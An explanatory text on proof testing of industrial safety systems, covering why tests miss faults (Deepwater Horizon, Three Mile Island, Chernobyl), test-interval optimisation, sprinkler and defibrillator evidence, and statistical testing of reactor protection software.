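HSE has observed that periodic testing sometimes leaves failures unrevealed, and it gives five reasons. It supplies some of the examples below itself.

1. Testing some components would destroy them. A canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for instance, is spent once it has discharged.
2. The crew cannot test some components in the usual way while the process is running. Fully closing a shutdown valve would interrupt production.
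3. Some tests would expose workers to other hazards, such as high pressure or toxic and flammable materials.
4. Some failure modes are impossible to test directly. A pipeline valve may have to close against the rush of fluid from a burst pipe, but no operator will burst the pipe to find out whether it can.
5. The test method may be too limited to reveal every failure mode, particularly in redundant channels and in self-diagnostics. If either of two channels can close a valve, for example, the valve will close even when one channel is dead.

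Crews usually know when a test would destroy a part, stop production or hurt someone, and can do something else instead, for example inspect the part or replace it on a schedule. An inadequate test method is harder to notice because the test goes as planned and the equipment passes.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. On the seabed, 'blowout preventer' equipment sat on top of the well to seal it in such an event. It was a tall stack of devices that could close around the drillpipe or across the open hole. One of these, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut through the pipe and then seal the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes four emergency functions that could close it:

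- The emergency disconnect system closed the ram and released the rig from the well when someone on board pressed a button.
- The deadman system closed the ram automatically if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.
- The autoshear closed the ram if the upper part of the preventer accidentally came away from the lower part.
- Remotely operated underwater vehicles could close the ram from the seabed.

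Four ways of starting the action sound like generous protection, but all four relied on the same ram to finish it.

At about 9:47 that evening, the crew sealed the well by closing another device, a pipe ram, around the drillpipe. Gas already above the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came two minutes later. Someone then pressed the disconnect button, but there was no sign that it had any effect. The explosions had probably cut the lines to the rig, and the loss of those lines should have triggered the deadman.

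Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could carry out the deadman sequence. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four was meant to be enough. To close the ram, a pod had to open a solenoid valve. The valve had two electrical coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open it alone.

Both pods had faults. In the blue pod, investigators found missing, broken and disconnected wires and a 27-volt battery too weak to operate the solenoid valves. The Board believes the bad wiring falsely indicated that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod then ran on its battery, monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, until the battery was flat. In the yellow pod, someone had wired the solenoid valve incorrectly, so its two coils' magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut when both computers powered it.

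The Board concludes that another fault probably allowed the yellow pod to work. The 9-volt battery in one of its computers was flat, so only one coil received current and the valve opened. The ram then closed on a drillpipe that had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. The blades punctured the pipe without severing it, and the well, which the pipe ram had sealed minutes earlier, began to flow again.

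### Why the routine tests had not found the faults

At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required testing of the deadman. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that such systems had almost no diagnostics, and that the first sign of a failed battery or sensor would be the system's failure to act when needed.

The rules required a weekly test of the blind shear ram, but the crew could satisfy them with a low-pressure closing function meant for a hole with no pipe in it. The emergency systems used a high-pressure function controlled by a different solenoid valve, the one with the wiring error in the yellow pod. The weekly test could therefore confirm that the ram moved without testing the valve needed to close it in an emergency.

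A proper test of the valve alone would have revealed the fault. Emails suggest that staff on the rig had rebuilt the valve. The preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had instructions for testing rebuilt valves. These included powering the two coils together, and this valve would have stayed shut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had carried out the test. If the coils had been powered only one at a time, the valve would have passed both times. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring error and was used during ordinary drilling, yet the daily reports mention no problem with the equipment it controlled. This may be because a miswired valve can open intermittently if one coil receives power slightly before the other.

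Testing the whole deadman system at once could also have missed the faults. Suppose each of the four computers, with its own wiring and battery, either works or does not, which gives 16 possible combinations. The system fails the test only when all four are dead. It passes in the other 15 combinations, 14 of which include at least one hidden fault.

Cameron's factory test avoided this problem by running the sequence from each computer separately. The tester first cut the power and communications and waited 30 seconds to confirm that the deadman did not act. The tester then cut the hydraulic pressure too, and the deadman had to act within 15 seconds. The test was repeated with the hydraulic pressure cut first. According to the Board, the blue pod would have acted too early, exposing its wiring fault. US rules changed after the accident to require tests of deadman systems. But when the Board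 reported in 2014, the latest industry standard still did not call for testing the four computers independently, so a preventer with the same faults could have passed.

### Where the investigators disagree

The Chemical Safety Board inferred what happened that night, and its account contradicts several earlier ones. The ram may instead have closed two days later, when underwater vehicles triggered the autoshear. Video supports an activation then but does not rule out an earlier one. Transocean argued that the blue pod had fired successfully on 20 April and that its battery ran down afterwards. The Board rejects this, though nobody ran tests to establish how or when the pod's wires got into that condition.

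Part of the dispute arose from a mistake in testing the valve. Earlier reports stated that the yellow pod's valve had opened with both coils powered, which would have made the wiring error harmless. The Board explains that staff at the forensic contractor, Det Norske Veritas, had misunderstood the switches on the test equipment, so they powered both coils when they meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. Once corrected for this mistake, the results showed that the valve always opened with one coil powered and, with a single exception, stayed shut with both powered.

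Investigators also disagree about why the pipe buckled. The Board mainly blames the high pressure that built up inside the pipe when the crew sealed the well around it. Other investigators blamed the weight of equipment above the preventer or the force of the flow, and the Board cannot rule out the weight explanation.

These accounts differ on which fault mattered on the night. The test programme was weak whichever account is right, because the weekly test would have missed the yellow pod's wiring error.

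### Load, links and unforeseen conditions

The preventer had three kinds of weakness that also occur in other safeguards. One kind appears only under real load. Operators do not routinely test whether a shear ram can cut drillpipe, because cutting can damage the ram. They rely instead on factory tests and the maker's ratings. According to Cameron's 2007 formulas, the Deepwater Horizon's ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe used for most of the drilling at Macondo. The ram had cut pipe of that size once, in 2003, but one success is weak evidence that it could do so reliably. The pipe in place on 20 April was smaller.

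Other faults lie in parts of the emergency sequence that no test covers, as with the high-pressure solenoid valve or the mismatched ranges of the level transmitter and its logic. Comparing the test with the emergency sequence step by step can reveal these faults in advance.

The hardest faults to find by testing depend on conditions that nobody thought to include. Cameron had designed the shear ram to cut a pipe in the centre of the well, and later modelling indicated that it could not cut one lying off-centre. If the Board is right about the buckling, the crew created that condition by closing the pipe ram, a sensible step that sealed the well. A test programme could have checked every computer, coil and battery without revealing this weakness. Records of how safeguards perform in real emergencies are therefore a useful check on test results.

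### What crews find in tests offshore

Norway has unusually complete records of proof tests. Its offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes them in RNNP, an annual survey of risk levels. The companies submit the data themselves, as *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* (Vinnem, 2025) explains. The table gives results for selected equipment, taken from Havtil's *Sammendragsrapport 2025* (2026), which summarizes the 2025 survey. The riser valves are emergency shutdown valves on the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed. Blowdown valves release pressure from process equipment, and deluge valves let water into the firefighting system.

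| Equipment and test | Facilities reporting | Average tests per facility | Average share failing | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Riser valves, closing | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 1% |
| Riser valves, leakage | 68 | 7 | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Deluge valves | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% |

Havtil calculates the share of failures at each facility and then averages over facilities, so one with five tests counts as much as one with 500. This makes the valve figures less stable than they look. A facility that does 12 closing tests a year records either no failures or at least 8 per cent. Only six of the 70 facilities exceeded the norm for closing tests in 2025, and their failure shares must have been around 15 per cent each to produce an average of 1.3 per cent. Over the period since 2007,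 30 facilities have exceeded the norm.

Valves failed the leakage tests at least as often as the closing tests, and a partial stroke could not have revealed those leaks. The figures must also be halved to compare them with an average PFD, as in the λτ/2 formula. For closing riser valves, 1.3 per cent corresponds to a PFD of about 0.0065, counting only the faults the test can reveal.

Several types of equipment that used to miss the norm are improving, and Havtil suggests that greater awareness and better testing may be the reason. The share of tests that fail is an ambiguous measure of improvement, because a more thorough test finds more faults in the same equipment, and a facility could lower that share by testing less thoroughly.

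### What sprinklers do in real fires

Sprinklers face enough real fires to provide a record of their performance outside tests. Counting these demands is harder than counting tests, because someone has to decide which fires should have set the sprinklers off. South Wales Fire and Rescue Service (2019) describes 1,316 fires in England from 2011/12 to 2015/16 in buildings whose sprinklers did not operate. Fire services had recorded a reason for 879 of them. In 370 the fire was outside the area that the sprinklers covered, and in 115 it was too small to activate them. The system should have worked in only 57. The service put operational reliability at 94 per cent. The 57 exclude another 18 fires in which the system was turned off, which a plant engineer would also count as failures on demand.

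The US figures have a clearer denominator because they count only fires large enough to activate the sprinklers. NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that from 2015 to 2019 sprinklers operated in 92 per cent of these fires and controlled the fire in 96 per cent of those where they operated. Out of 100 such fires, sprinklers therefore controlled about 88, failed to operate in about eight, and operated without controlling the fire in about four.

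The association's 2024 report covers 2017 to 2021. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024), which draws on it, gives an annual average of 52,948 fires, probably those in buildings with sprinklers, and reports that sprinklers were present in 11 per cent of structure fires. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* quotes association figures, apparently from the same report, showing that 89 per cent of sprinklers operated effectively. Among those that failed, 61 per cent had been shut off beforehand and 15 per cent failed because of manual intervention. An older NFPA fact sheet (2017) gives almost the same shut-off share, 59 per cent, and reports that in 51 per cent of the fires in which sprinklers operated but were ineffective, the water did not reach the fire.

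Together, these figures imply that a closed supply makes the sprinklers fail in about five of every 100 fires large enough to need them. Offshore crews found faults in only 1.2 per cent of deluge valve tests, but that figure is not directly comparable because it covers a single component on closely regulated platforms rather than complete systems in ordinary buildings. The causes of the sprinkler failures still show how much a component test can miss. A sprinkler head in perfect condition may have no water supply, or an obstruction may keep its water from reaching the fire. A flow test would reveal a closed supply valve, but only if someone ran the test after the valve was closed and before the fire.

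## When testing does harm, and how often to test

Testing a safety function can also weaken it. A test may take the function out of service, wear out the equipment, leave the function disabled by mistake, or create a hazard of its own. So beyond some frequency, testing more often does more harm than good.

### Time out of service

Crews often have to bypass a safety function to test it, so that a simulated high level, for example, does not shut down the plant. If a real demand comes during the bypass, nothing responds. Suppose that each test takes the function out of service for d hours and the crew tests it every τ hours. Testing then makes the function unavailable for a share d/τ of the time, on top of the λτ/2 from hidden failures:

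Unavailability = λτ/2 + d/τ

A longer interval raises the λτ/2 term and lowers the d/τ term. The total is lowest where a small change in τ makes no difference to it, which is where λ/2 − d/τ² = 0. Solving for τ gives the best interval:

τ = √(2d/λ)

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the total is √(2λd). The example channel used earlier has a λ of 0.000002 per hour. If each test takes 4 hours, the best interval is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and the unavailability is 0.004.

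| Test interval | From hidden failures | From time out of service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.0240 |
| 1 month | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.0062 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 6 months | 0.0044 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 0.0005 | 0.0092 |
| 2 years | 0.0175 | 0.0002 | 0.0177 |

Weekly tests are worse than a test every two years, but near the best interval the exact choice matters little. Halving or doubling the 2,000 hours raises the total by only 25 per cent, to 0.005. This helps because λ is so uncertain. If the true failure rate were four times the assumed one, the best interval would be 1,000 hours, and a crew that still tested every 2,000 hours would be only 25 per cent above the lowest possible total.

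d should include only the hours when the process was running and the function could not have responded to a demand. If the crew tests during a plant shutdown, d is zero, and only the other drawbacks of testing limit how often to do it.

Some American nuclear plants once had a rule that led to far too much testing. When one part of an emergency system was out of service, staff had to test the remaining parts, and often unrelated systems too, as often as every day. The Vermont Yankee plant asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the rule, and in 1988 submitted an analysis of two systems. The analysis weighed the faults that the extra tests would find against the time lost to testing and repairs. NRC's *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994), which reproduces part of a 1992 review of nuclear plant tests, gives the results. Daily testing made the core spray system,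 which cools the reactor in an emergency, unavailable at least four times as much as monthly testing did, and the diesel generators about three times as much.

The plant stood to benefit from this result, but its analysis left out wear and the chance that a test would upset the reactor, both of which would have strengthened its case. NRC staff had reached similar conclusions elsewhere and recommended abolishing the rule, except when a diesel generator fails from a cause that might also affect the others. Plant staff should then test the others within eight hours, because an extra test is justified when there is a specific reason to suspect a fault.

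### Wear from testing diesel generators

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems if grid power fails. In an emergency, a generator may have to reach full speed within about 10 seconds and then take on its electrical load in steps over roughly a minute. The obvious test is to start it cold and load it just as quickly.

By 1983 many in the industry were concerned that fast cold start tests were damaging diesel generators. NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), a letter to every operating plant, asked how many fast cold starts each engine had undergone in the past year, and how many were for tests, for maintenance and for real demands. Seven months later, NRC's *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984) stated that the tests did cause premature degradation and asked plants how they would reduce them. The accompanying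 model rules required a start from ambient temperature every 184 days instead of every month.

The 1992 review found that a fast start did little harm if the crew lubricated the engine beforehand, as had become common. The main cause of accelerated degradation was fast loading, from zero to full load within two minutes, which could wear piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times faster than normal. Manufacturers recommended taking 30 minutes or more to reach full load. NRC staff therefore proposed gradual loading in all tests except the simulated loss of grid power, which plants ran about every 18 months. The more frequent tests would still find an engine that could not start or run, and the simulated power loss would check that it could accept its load in time.

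The review also cites a study of 585 failures among 136 diesel generators from January 1979 to early 1983. Surveillance testing caused 70 of them, or 12 per cent. This figure does not show how many faults the same tests found before the generators were needed in an emergency.

Regulators had been relying on frequent tests partly because the engines were unreliable. According to *Item B-56*, the NRC's history of this safety issue, generators at operating plants had been starting on about 94 per cent of demands, against a goal of 99 per cent for new plants. Under the NRC's 1992 model rules for Westinghouse reactors, an engine that had failed four of its last 25 tests had to be tested weekly until it passed seven in a row. An engine that starts only 90 per cent of the time has a 48 per cent chance of passing seven consecutive tests (0.9<sup>7</sup>), so the rule could add wear without giving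 much assurance that anyone had fixed the problem.

The NRC moved away from this approach in the 1990s. Its revised guidance of 1993 dropped cold fast starts and reduced the extra testing after failures. A 1994 memorandum, Grimes's *Forwarding of Proposed NRC Generic Letter Regarding Removal of Accelerated Testing*, concerned a proposal to remove that extra testing from plants' operating rules. While preparing the 1993 guidance, NRC staff put reliability across the industry at 98 per cent. Gentler testing may have contributed to the improvement, but it is hard to say how much because plants had also introduced wider reliability programmes.

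The effect of wear on the best test interval depends on whether the damage accumulates. Suppose each test has a probability w of causing one extra hidden failure at some random time before the next test. That failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so it adds w/2 to the unavailability however often the crew tests. Damage that accumulates from one test to the next raises λ itself, so testing less often can improve reliability.

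### A safeguard left disabled at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but no water reached the two steam generators because a valve on the line to each was closed. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier to test the emergency system, and most likely nobody had reopened them.

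The control room had lights showing the valves' positions, but operators later testified that a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights. A shift supervisor said he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit there. Nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed. After eight minutes, an operator discovered that the valves were closed, and opened them.

The delay probably did little to cause the partial meltdown that followed. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The closed feedwater valves distracted them in the first minutes. If the valves had stayed closed for longer while the plant needed emergency feedwater, the mistake could have mattered much more.

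Let q be the chance that a test leaves the function disabled until the next test. In that case the function is unavailable for the whole interval, so the mistake adds about q to the average:

Unavailability ≈ λτ/2 + d/τ + q

The new term does not contain τ because testing more often corrects each mistake sooner but creates more opportunities to make one, and the two effects cancel. If q is 1 per cent, the example channel has an unavailability of 0.014 at its best interval of 2,000 hours. The mistakes alone account for 0.01, the SIL 2 limit, so no test interval can bring the channel within that band.

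If a second person checks independently after each test and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, q falls to 0.1 per cent and the total to 0.005. The checker has to examine the equipment itself, because someone who only reads the tester's signed checklist will probably repeat the error. At Buncefield, the checker would have had to look for the padlock on the lever of the high-level switch.

Regular checks between tests also help, even if they are much simpler than a test. Suppose nobody checks the work straight afterwards, but a daily inspection of valve positions finds any mistake within 24 hours. The 1 per cent of tests that go wrong would then leave the channel disabled for at most 24 hours out of 2,000, adding at most 0.00012 to the fraction of time it is unavailable, instead of 0.01. At Three Mile Island, inspectors making such daily checks would have had about two days to find the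 closed valves.

The test had also defeated the plant's redundancy, since both lines were shut. The earlier two-channel example had an average PFD of 0.00054. If the same crew tests both channels in one visit and has a 1 per cent chance of leaving both disabled, that mistake adds 0.01 to the average PFD, about 18 times as much as all the hidden failures. Testing the channels on different days, with a check in between, makes it less likely that both will be left disabled. According to the NRC review, spreading tests out requires overtime and repeated setup, and more visits to the protection cabinets may increase the chance of accidentally shutting down the reactor.

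### The Chernobyl turbine test

The explosion at Chernobyl's Unit 4 on 26 April 1986 happened during a test of an emergency power supply. The designers intended that if the plant lost outside power, the turbine would power the reactor's cooling pumps as it slowed down. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply adequate power for long enough, and staff had tried modified equipment in 1984 and 1985.

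*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, revises the account that Soviet experts gave in 1986. The test was planned for a thermal power of about 700 megawatts. On the afternoon of 25 April, the regional grid controller asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency core cooling disconnected. When the operators resumed the power reduction that night, power fell unexpectedly to 30 megawatts. They withdrew almost all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, but could raise power to only 200 megawatts. They then changed the plan on the spot and went ahead with the test.

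At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, so did four of the eight pumps circulating water through the reactor, and more of the water turned to steam. In this type of reactor, under those conditions, more steam sped up the chain reaction, which produced still more steam. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

The shutdown system probably made things worse. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, but alarms for a rapid rise in power came after three. Engineers at another plant had discovered this flaw in 1983, but many believed the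 conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

The IAEA says nobody knows for certain what started the power surge at Chernobyl, although the control rods were probably decisive. Its advisers rejected the popular belief that the crew caused the accident by switching off the emergency cooling. The approved test plan included that step, and the advisers thought it had no effect on the accident, though they saw leaving the cooling off for 11 hours as evidence of a poor attitude to safety. They blamed the reactor's design more than the 1986 account had, but still condemned the unapproved changes to the test.

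A Soviet commission, whose findings the report reproduces, did not object to testing the emergency supply realistically, but it criticized the planners for not knowing how the reactor would behave in the planned conditions. It also thought that the reactor's designers and the regulator should have had to approve the test because it changed the power supply to essential equipment, though the rules at the time did not require this. Anyone planning a similar test can ask people who understand the whole plant to review it, and can set limits beyond which the crew must stop. In this test, the reactor was at 200 megawatts instead of 700, which was a clear reason to stop.

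The risk of an accident during a test can also enter the calculation of the best interval. Let h be the chance that a test directly causes an accident as serious as an unmet demand, and let D be the number of demands per hour. The combined frequency of accidents is:

D × (λτ/2 + d/τ) + h/τ

This is lowest at τ = √(2(d + h/D)/λ), so the danger of the test has the same effect as h/D extra hours out of service. The example channel faces 0.2 demands a year. If one test in 10,000 causes an accident, h/D is 4.4 hours and the best interval rises from 2,000 hours to about 2,900. Where real demands are rarer, the same danger from testing matters more, because each test prevents less harm.

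### Implanted defibrillators without an activation test

Doctors have directly compared testing a safeguard with not testing it. An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it if it detects a dangerous rhythm. The worst is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Surgeons used to test each new device during the implant operation by deliberately causing fibrillation and letting the device stop it. In the usual procedure, doctors induce fibrillation twice, and the device has to stop it with a shock at least 10 joules below its maximum, to leave a safety margin. *ICD Shock, Not Ventricular Fibrillation, Causes Elevation of High Sensitive Troponin T*, which describes this procedure, reports a randomised trial that traced a rise in a marker of heart-muscle damage to the test shock and not to the fibrillation.

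Before the trials, opinion favoured a minimal test. *Defibrillation Testing of the Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator*, published in 2007, recommended inducing fibrillation once, because nearly all patients would pass, complications were rare, and no prospective study had followed untested patients.

*The Year in Cardiology 2015* summarizes two randomised trials, both published that year, that compared implanting defibrillators with and without testing them. NORDIC ICD assigned 1,077 patients receiving their first defibrillator to have it implanted with a test (540) or without one (537), and found no difference in how well the devices stopped dangerous rhythms during follow-up. In SIMPLE, which followed 2,500 patients for an average of 3.1 years, routine testing did not reduce deaths from abnormal heart rhythms. The review concluded that testing was no longer necessary in routine, uncomplicated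 implants.

The test may have had a small benefit that these trials could not detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of devices would fail the test, that 20 per cent of patients have a dangerous rhythm during the trial, and that a third of the devices that would fail the test would also fail when the patient needed them. The last share is below 100 per cent because the test demands a safety margin and a device can deliver another, stronger shock if one fails. Among 1,250 untested patients, 25 would have a suspect device, five of those would need it, and fewer than two would come to harm that a test might have prevented. A trial with 1,250 patients in each group could not distinguish two extra deaths from chance. Complications in one test out of 750 would cancel the benefit if they were equally serious.

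The balance changes if faults are more common. If 20 per cent of devices were suspect instead of 2, omitting the test would harm about 17 of the 1,250 patients. This is why doctors have been slower to drop the test for subcutaneous defibrillators, a later type whose shock comes from a wire under the skin instead of one inside the heart. *The Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator* reports that a single shock stopped induced fibrillation in 94.7 per cent of cases in the trial that led to US approval. A later US registry recorded successful tests in 98.7 per cent of patients tested. In *Defibrillation testing during implantation of the subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, van der Stuijt, Quast and Knops (2020) warn against applying the SIMPLE and NORDIC ICD results to these devices. Guidelines still recommended the test at that time, although many doctors omitted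 it, and retrospective studies disagreed about whether that was safe.

People with abnormally thick heart muscle may also be exceptions, because doctors often expect them to need stronger shocks. However, *Implantable cardioverter–defibrillator in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes the evidence on what predicts that need as conflicting. New designs need testing too, because nobody yet knows their failure rate. *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* reports that investigators in the LEADR trial of a thinner defibrillator wire induced fibrillation in at least the first 95 patients who completed the testing protocol. Those tests assess the design, so later patients can benefit from the results without being tested themselves.

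The SIMPLE and NORDIC ICD trials concern a single test of new equipment at installation. They don't support abandoning periodic tests of a shutdown valve, which may work on its first day and seize three years later. If the valve fails when needed, many people could also die, so even a rare fault can justify testing for it.

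## How many test demands show that protective software will act

A shutdown valve needs periodic tests because it can seize between them. Protective software does not seize or corrode, so if it passes a test today and nobody changes it, it will pass the same test next year. Repeating the test reveals nothing new about the code. Operators of computer-based protection systems repeat tests, typically every two or three months, to find failed hardware. To learn more about the software, testers have to give it demands it has not been tested on. The number it handles without a failure determines how low a PFD they can claim.

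### Where chance comes in

A program that fails on one input will always fail on it, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the next demand is one it handles wrongly. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official UK study group on computers in nuclear safety, gives two further reasons for uncertainty. Nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure, since the developers would otherwise have fixed the fault. Designers can also be wrong about which inputs are possible. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket failed because it reused software from Ariane 4, and that software met launch conditions it was not designed for.

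Duplicating the equipment gives little protection against design faults. Two computers that run the same program on the same readings will fail on the same demand, whereas two valves of the same type will rarely seize in the same week. In the beta-factor model, β for such faults is close to 100 per cent. Writing a second, different program gives only limited protection, because programs written by separate teams tend to fail on similar inputs. Sometimes this happens because the teams worked from the same flawed specification. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. On that assumption, two different programs with a PFD of 0.001 each would have a combined PFD of about 0.0001, rather than the 0.000001 that independence would give.

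### From failure-free demands to a PFD

Suppose that software has a PFD of p, and testers give it n demands, each drawn at random and independently of the others. It handles each demand correctly with a probability of 1 − p, and all of them with a probability of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have confidence C that the PFD is no worse than p, the testers choose n so that software with a PFD of exactly p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

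(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of demands, all of which the software must handle correctly:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 4.6/p at 99 per cent confidence and 3/p at 95 per cent. The last column of the table uses five minutes per test, the average that Littlewood and colleagues report for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

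| PFD claimed | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence | Testing time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1.6 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Littlewood and colleagues thought that testing might support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0001, at considerable expense, but could not support values orders of magnitude lower. Running copies of the software on several test rigs would shorten the testing time but would not make the simulated demands more realistic.

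Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn that 99 per cent confidence in a PFD of 0.001 leaves a 1 per cent doubt, within which the true PFD could be anywhere from 0.001 up to 1. They prefer a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor states a belief about the PFD before the tests, updates it with the results, and calculates the chance that future demands will succeed. If the assessor starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n demands without failure the chance that the next m also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,603 successes, that is 99.1 per cent for the next 40 demands, but only 50 per cent for the next 4,603.

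If the software fails on one demand, the test could still support the original claim statistically, provided that this is the only failure in 6,636 demands. But a regulator will not accept a protection system with a known fault, so the developers have to correct it and test again. One proposal was to treat the corrected software as new and require another 4,603 demands. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. Their rule requires 6,634 more demands without failure if the software fails on the first demand, 5,635 if it fails on the 1,000th, and only 2,033 if it fails at the end of the planned test.

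Their rule assumes that the correction introduces no new fault, which is optimistic. Starting again from zero avoids giving credit for tests of the earlier version. But software with a PFD of 0.001 has a 1 per cent chance of passing each attempt, so with enough attempts it would eventually pass without having improved.

### The reactor protection software at Sizewell B

The main protection system at Sizewell B has four redundant channels that run identical copies of the software. Littlewood and colleagues give its target as a PFD of 0.001 for shutting down the reactor and keeping it safe afterwards. A simpler, hard-wired backup system has a target of 0.0001. In 1991 the regulator judged that 0.0001 was the best PFD anyone could claim for software in such a system, and only if the developers met a demanding list of requirements.

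The reliance on software was controversial. In The Independent, Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, asked whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Roy White of Nuclear Electric, the station's operator, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

Littlewood and Wright describe the test demands for an unnamed reactor whose details match Sizewell B. Each demand was a set of simulated sensor readings that required the reactor to shut down. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain how testers build such readings. The testers list the events that could threaten the reactor, such as a loss of coolant, a pump failure or a control rod failure, and estimate how often each would happen. They then simulate how each event would change the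 temperatures, pressures, coolant flows and neutron levels. The right response is easy to determine because every simulated event should end in a shutdown. The protection system also resets after a shutdown, so testers can run thousands of demands in succession without waiting the months or years that would separate real ones.

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described tests planned for the second half of that year on representative equipment. Littlewood and colleagues report that the safety assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met its 0.001 target. The assessors relied on dynamic tests, the quality of the software's development and analysis of the finished product. Others thought that randomly drawn, statistically representative demands would have given greater confidence. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the final version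 did undergo 5,000 simulated demands to support the 0.001 claim at 99 per cent confidence. At five minutes each, these would have taken about 17 days.

Littlewood and Wright say the operator volunteered these tests outside the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments. Bishop and Povyakalo instead describe them as part of a programme the regulator required. They also say the testers had the hardware for only one component of the system, so the 5,000 demands did not exercise the whole system at once.

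### Realistic demands, a reliable judge and unchanged software

The formula is valid only if the test demands follow the real demand profile. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator must produce readings that the plant could produce, and with the right frequencies. Suppose that software handles every demand correctly except for one in 100 pump failures. If pump failures make up 1 per cent of the test demands, the software has a PFD of 0.0001 in the tests and a 63 per cent chance of passing all 4,603. If pump failures make up 20 per cent of real demands, its PFD in service is 0.002, twice the value that the tests were meant to rule out.

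*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which runs the UK's nuclear power stations, tests purchased devices in this way. One programme tested relays that protect the motors of reactor gas circulators. The programme cost £50,000 to £70,000, took about a year to specify, run and analyse, and supported a PFD below 0.01. The test plan gave each of the relay's four protective functions a weight of exactly one quarter in every operating sequence. These equal weights look more like a convenient assumption than measured frequencies, though this matters less for a claim as modest as 0.01.

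The testers also need a reliable way to judge each result. If their method misses half of all failures, 4,603 apparent successes support a PFD no better than 0.002. EDF had no simple criterion, such as whether the reactor shut down, for judging a new controller that vents steam pressure. It therefore compared the controller's behaviour with that of a model and of the obsolete device being replaced. The comparison revealed a wrong setting.

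Settings count as part of the software, so changing them invalidates earlier test results. Another EDF device had to raise an alarm when the strain on a structure changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In tests, it missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded the interval in its settings down to a multiple of five seconds. A strain that rises steadily by 61 units in seven seconds rises by only about 44 in five, which would explain the missed alarms. EDF changed the settings and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures. Inspecting the settings alone would not have caught this fault, because staff had correctly entered seven seconds.

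### If the tests are not independent

The formula also assumes that the result of one test does not affect the chance of passing the next. This may be wrong if a simulator keeps producing easy demands, or if a broken checking program reports every result as a pass. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, developed a method for assessors who think the assumption is probably right but are not sure. Their model has two unknowns, the PFD and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if that probability equals the PFD, and successes and failures come in clusters if it is higher. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, and software with a PFD of 0.001 has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

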